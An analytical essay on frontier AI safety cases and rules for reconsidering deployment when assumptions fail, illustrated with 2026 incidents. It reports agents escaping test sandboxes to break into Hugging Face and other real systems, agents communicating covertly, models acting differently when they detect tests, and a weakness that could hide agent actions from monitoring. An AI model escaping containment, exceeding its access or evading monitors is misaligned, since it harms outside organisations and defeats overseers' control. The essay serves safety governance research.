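Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, make the more basic criticism that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of its method. In other industries, engineers begin the case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI safety cases mostly try to show, after training, that a finished model is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its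 designers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety.

Critics also find smaller faults in safety cases. One published template supports its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. Others split the case by stage, with a separate "pretraining safety case", for example, although decisions at one stage affect the next. The danger is "paper safety", the field's term for a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

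Their example covers two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after deployment. A developer would first try to remove the danger, then reduce it, then record what remains and who accepted it. For weapons, this might mean filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and adding further safeguards for requests that still get through.

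The criticism is largely fair, and it matters for replacing a risk model. A developer that has recorded why it expected each safeguard to work can trace a surprise back to a particular decision. A developer that has only a set of passed tests learns little more than that the tests were inadequate. The comparison with engines is limited, though, because an engineer can predict how a thicker turbine blade will behave. Nobody can yet predict reliably which capabilities a training run will produce, so careful decisions during development can't replace tests on the finished model.

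Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. The method came from mature technologies, and it loses value when the dangers are numerous, vague or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so a well-written one may make people too confident. Updating its indicators every day wouldn't remove this problem.

### Choosing when the numbers are poor

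Ziosi and colleagues' review lists the choice of a decision rule under high uncertainty as an open problem. Some developers weigh benefits against risks when setting deployment standards. But cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical choices under high uncertainty, and it has trouble with harms that nobody can price. Robust Decision Making, which tests plans against thousands of possible futures, was designed for such conditions, but its suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested.

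Developers often avoid the problem by asking only how much risk a new model adds, compared with its predecessor, a competitor's model or a world without AI. This marginal risk is easier to estimate, but if the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without anyone approving it. Suppose the AI agent company accepts any update that adds no more than 0.2 failures a month. Seven updates that each add 0.2 would look harmless individually, but together they would raise the average from 1 to 2.4 failures a month, and unrestricted operation would no longer be the better choice. The company therefore needs a fixed limit on the monthly average as well as a limit on how much each update can add.

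There is also no agreed way to combine different risks. A model's risks from cyberattacks, fraud and weapons might each be acceptable but together be too high. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model. They also point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this. A rule that applies only from public release would miss this internal use.

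A stress test would be a reasonable next step, and it could start with the ransomware model. A developer could run the model for each release plan with 1 or 40 attacking groups, 75 or 500 attempts a year, and safeguards that stop nearly everything or almost nothing, instead of averaging over the ranges. It could then look for the combinations in which wide release does much worse than limited release. The nine experts wouldn't have to agree on a best estimate. But every run would still assume that attackers follow the listed steps, so none would cover a new kind of attack.

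## A replacement rule for a frontier AI deployment

A stress test can help a developer choose a release plan, but the developer also needs to know what to do when an assumption behind the plan fails. The rule below is one answer, assembled from the methods explained so far. Some developers already use parts of it, but the whole rule is not existing practice.

1. List the assumptions on which the deployment rests.
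2. Separate the assumptions that a single observation can refute from the statistical ones, which only a run of results can discredit.
3. Give each assumption a trigger, a fallback mode, a named judge and an expiry date.
4. Write down possible replacements in advance, and choose from them if the assumption fails.
5. State in advance what will permit a return to full operation.

### The rule applied to the AI agent company

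A single observation can refute the assumption that the company's test environments have no route to the internet. If an agent under test connects to an outside computer, the company can reject that assumption without asking how improbable the connection was. But the assumption that failures are rare and independent is statistical, and even a month with six failures is possible under Model A. The company therefore needs a measure of improbability, such as a likelihood ratio, before it gives that assumption up.

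The company might write down the following plan.

| Assumption | Trigger | Fallback mode | Judge | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments have no route to the internet | One successful connection to an outside computer | Stop all tests in environments of that type | Head of security | Each round of tests |
| The safeguards run on every task | One task completed without them | Restricted operation | Head of security | One month |
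| The monitoring system reports at least nine failures in ten | Likelihood ratio of 100, from planted failures | Restricted operation | Outside auditor | Three months |
| Failures average one a month | Likelihood ratio of 100, from monthly counts | Restricted operation | Head of safety | Three months |
| Failures are independent | Likelihood ratio of 100, from months with six or more failures | Restricted operation | Head of safety | Three months |

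The fallback mode begins automatically, and a judge who is not responsible for sales decides only whether the alarm was false. During restricted operation, the company's staff attack the safeguards and plant failures to keep evidence coming in.

An expiry date makes an assumption lapse unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. Without one, an assumption that has no good trigger would stay in force indefinitely. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes something similar for public bodies. Named triggers would automatically tighten access to a system or suspend it, and officials would review their arrangements every quarter or half-year even if nothing had gone wrong. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework.

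The candidate replacements for the failure-count model are Models B and C, and the company chooses between them using the complete record. It needs a different list of candidates for an agent that reaches the internet. Someone may have set up one environment wrongly, the isolation method may have a flaw that any agent could exploit, or the agents may look for a way out whenever a task seems impossible. Each explanation needs a different repair. The company should write the explanations down before any alarm, because the one with the easiest repair will look attractive once everybody wants to get back to work. If an engineer thinks of another explanation after the alarm, the company should accept it only if it succeeds on later evidence or the engineer can point to the broken part.

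The company returns to full operation once someone has found and removed the cause and people who didn't make the repair have tried and failed to reproduce the problem. After repairing its monitoring system, for example, the company could plant 30 new failures. If the system reports all of them, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten.

### Sharing out the false alarms

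A company that tests several assumptions will have more false alarms than one that tests a single assumption. Suppose the company will accept a 5% chance of ever stopping the service by mistake. If it tests five assumptions and divides this equally, each gets 1%. By Ville's inequality, the likelihood ratio against an assumption must then reach 1/0.01 = 100, instead of the 20 that would be enough for a single assumption. The total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the assumptions are related.

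The higher threshold makes detection slower. If failures really average two a month, twice what Model A predicts, the delay formula gives

$$\frac{\ln 20}{2\ln 2 - 1} \approx 7.8 \text{ months}, \qquad \frac{\ln 100}{2\ln 2 - 1} \approx 11.9 \text{ months}.$$

The expected wait grows from about 8 to about 12 months. A jump to four failures a month is much easier to detect. The wait for that grows only from 1.2 to 1.8 months, and the company loses about 3 units from the added delay.

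Bursts of failures are a bigger problem. After the record 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, the earlier bet of 2% a month on "six or more failures" had grown to about $32, which passes a threshold of 20 but not one of 100. Staking 10% a month would have produced about $111, but the company would have had to choose that stake before the burst.

Dividing the budget equally also wastes some of it, because an assumption that one reliable observation can refute hardly ever causes a false alarm. If the company keeps the whole 5% for the three statistical assumptions in its plan, the threshold falls to $60 and the wait to detect a doubled failure rate falls to 10.6 months. It could also pool the three bets and stop when their average reaches $20. This happens by the time any one of them reaches $60, and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The pooled alarm doesn't identify the assumption that failed, but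 the bet that has made the most money is a good place to start looking.

Detection is far quicker when the company can produce its own data, for example by planting failures for the monitoring system to report. Suppose the system reports only one failure in five, and the company bets on this rate against the assumption that it reports at least nine in ten. Each planted failure that the system misses multiplies the ratio by 8, and each one that it reports divides the ratio by 4.5. Three misses in a row, which the company could observe in an afternoon, bring the ratio to 512.

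### Tests that are slower than the technology

Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Task length therefore doubled roughly every four and a half months. At this pace, it grows by a factor of about three and a half during an 8-month wait and more than six during a 12-month wait.

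At least one developer's progress has since sped up. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, found that Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That index doesn't measure task length, so the two figures can't simply be multiplied.

Longer tasks do not necessarily cause more failures, and unrestricted operation would still be the better choice even if the failure rate doubled. But by the time a test rejects Model A, the company may be running agents very different from those that produced most of the record. If the failure rate doubles only after a quiet year, the wait for a rejection is about 21 months, or about 18 with CUSUM if the company accepts a 1% chance each year of a false alarm for this assumption.

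Statistical tests can therefore protect the company against large jumps in the failure rate, and against smaller changes that it can safely notice late. Because they can't protect it against a rare disaster or a system that changes faster than evidence accumulates, it also needs safety margins, triggers that respond to a single observation, and expiry dates that fall before the system can change much. The EU Code normally allows at most six months between reports on a developer's most capable models. At the 2025 pace, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about two and a half in that time.

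### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-known AI failures of 2026 involved assumptions that one observation could have refuted. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. It had wrongly assumed that the test environments would keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

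OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

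On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a route it knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. The people leading the response didn't realise that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had found new routes, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests on 20 July, 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

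The rule would have stopped the tests in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, but OpenAI might still have made the wrong repair. In early July it treated the problem as a particular set of open routes, and closing them worked for only a few days. OpenAI later said the problem was also that agents rarely gave up on a task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI had required a serious attempt to break out of the rebuilt system before resuming the tests, it might have learned in time that agents would find another route.

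OpenAI then paused some of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly and began monitoring agents' written reasoning in tests where it had not done so before. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the 2026 change closest to the automatic fallback in the rule.

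### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's assumption failed in a simpler way. An outside partner built test environments in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own role in the Hugging Face breach, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months. The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since checking the connection before each test would have been enough.

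Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It now has software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution.

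Anthropic also had to replace its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. If it had kept its July explanation, it could have closed the connection without addressing the models' behaviour.

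Anthropic's search for further cases shows why a trigger should be narrow. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent the 9.2 million that contained them for closer review. It found no other case as serious as the four. A trigger as broad as "a web address appears" would have stopped work constantly, so the agent company's trigger is a successful internet connection from an environment that should have none.

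An assumption can also fail for a long time with no visible consequence. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A monthly check that the filters were running would have revealed this, but counting harmful incidents would not.

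### The terms of a restart

In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months. The assumption that the environment was closed had failed again, but this time OpenAI acted on the evidence in the same month.

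OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents attack its research environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, including ways to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation.

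This was a much better return condition than July's, but OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition. On 22 October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

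Anthropic had set a return condition in April, months before it knew of the breaches. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found faults in more than 10% of the environments, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. Even so, Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A judge who dismisses an alarm as false should therefore have to record why, so that somebody else can check.

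### Too few events and misleading tests

Catastrophes are too rare to count, but a rule that depends on evidence can also use smaller failures. Many of these came before the serious ones in 2026, and developers can learn from each other's. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover breaches that it had missed for months, and Meta also reported that its models had broken into real systems during tests. A failure at one developer should therefore be a trigger at every developer that relies on the same assumption. This gives each developer more evidence to act on, though it doesn't help with a danger that gives no early signs.

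AI systems may also behave differently when people test them. Suppose a dangerous system can identify nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. It then misbehaves in 5% of all tests and has a 60% chance of passing ten in a row. If a safe system always passes, ten clean results multiply the odds that the system is safe by only 1.7. If the dangerous system couldn't identify any tests, the same results would multiply the odds by about a thousand.

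Anthropic has met this difficulty in practice. Its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. When it later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results do not show how they would behave in a real system. One of the company's monitors would also have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

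Test conditions can also make a system look worse. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use.

A developer can respond by giving bad test results much more weight than good ones. A bad result proves that the system can behave that way, but a good result should count for little unless the developer has reason to think the system could not tell it was being tested. The triggers should rely on network records and other evidence from outside the system, since the system's own statements may be misleading. These measures protect the rule against false reassurance but leave the developer with less evidence for returning to full operation.

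### Developers as judges of their own thresholds

A developer that sets its own threshold may move it when reaching it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. He would still like them to honour thresholds when a crossing seems not to count, because otherwise the commitment means little.

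Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about one of Anthropic's thresholds. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to have extended its internal monitoring. Its August 2026 risk report concluded that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

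METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Rodriguez gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes values above and below a doubling, so it can't settle whether a model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic should therefore have specified how sure it had to be before acting. It could have promised to act once it could no longer rule out a doubling, or once a doubling was more likely than not.

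An outside judge would help, but only with enough access and freedom. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a scope that excluded the warnings of May and June. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. That concern is legitimate, but readers can't check the conclusions that rest on the missing evidence.

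A safety team needs unusual independence to stop a service when a lot of money is at stake. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Wherever possible, AI developers should choose triggers that anyone can check, as anyone can count a bank's breaches under the Basel zones. "An agent connected to an outside computer" is much harder to dispute than "our research has doubled in speed". For thresholds that need judgement, the developer could name an outside judge in advance and give up the right to veto the verdict, while keeping the right to protect technical secrets. Even then, someone with legal power would have to enforce the fallback against a developer that ignored it.

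### Harms too large to wait for

If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a rule triggered by the first failure takes effect too late. A developer could instead use expected utility to act on the probability of a failure before one happens.

Suppose unrestricted operation gives the agent company an extra 4 a month, as under Model A, but carries a small chance each month of a disaster that would cost 100,000. The company should restrict the service if that chance is above 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 25,000. Under the rule of three, it would need 75,000 months without a disaster, more than 6,000 years, to show that the chance is lower, so it can't base this decision on a count of disasters.

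The managers may still be able to use expected utility to decide, even if they disagree about the chance of a disaster. If one puts the monthly chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000, both should restrict the service. If their estimates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, the disagreement affects the choice, and the calculation can't resolve it. They could look for evidence about how such a disaster would happen, or choose the option with the better worst case. Expected utility also leaves out any disaster that nobody has thought of, as it did when the company's list of models was too short.

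The company can use expected utility to decide whether to run the service, and the replacement rule to decide when to reconsider that decision. If an agent reaches the internet from a supposedly closed environment, the managers should stop the test and revise any probability of disaster that they based on the environment being closed.

### A registry of plans

Most of this planning still concerns a single company, although the consequences may reach many others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention has the higher expected value for threats to human survival. But if a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous events and a hundred independent ones occur, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Mengesha therefore argues that extra effort may now do the most good if it goes into preparing a shared response.

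The proposal is for a public authority to run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with changing membership would write a library of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file if-then plans for these scenarios. Each plan would name the threshold for action, the action and the resources set aside for it. The registry would date the plans, put them in a common format, and look for gaps and conflicts between them. It could publish the scenarios while restricting access to the plans.

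This would give a company knowledge of what others will do, which it can't write into its own rule. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they didn't know where the danger point was. Each person expected the others to hold back. Developers who don't know whether their rivals would pause have a similar reason to keep going.

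The registry could have covered a scenario like the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until four days later. A filed plan might have required every developer running hacking tests to check its network records as soon as a hosting company reported such an intrusion. That plan would have been useful even if the developers disagreed completely about the probability of a breach.

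Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond has to be larger than what the company expects to lose by acting. If the agent company believes Model A, it expects three months of restricted operation to cost it 12, so it would rather lose a bond of 10 than obey the trigger. The authority would also need a way to learn that the company had reached its trigger, which again requires outside access.

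The idea has precedents. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents. But these systems developed over decades, and the dangers they cover are easier to classify than those of general-purpose AI. Mengesha doubts that a worldwide registry is realistic while governments distrust one another, and suggests starting within one country, among a group of developers, or between two governments, such as those of the United States and the United Kingdom.

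Nobody has yet tried the registry, and Mengesha acknowledges several ways it could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might influence it to leave out inconvenient ones. People might treat a filed plan as proof that a company is ready. Companies might also file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of this, since a company that promises to stop its agents within 30 minutes can be asked to do so when there is no emergency.
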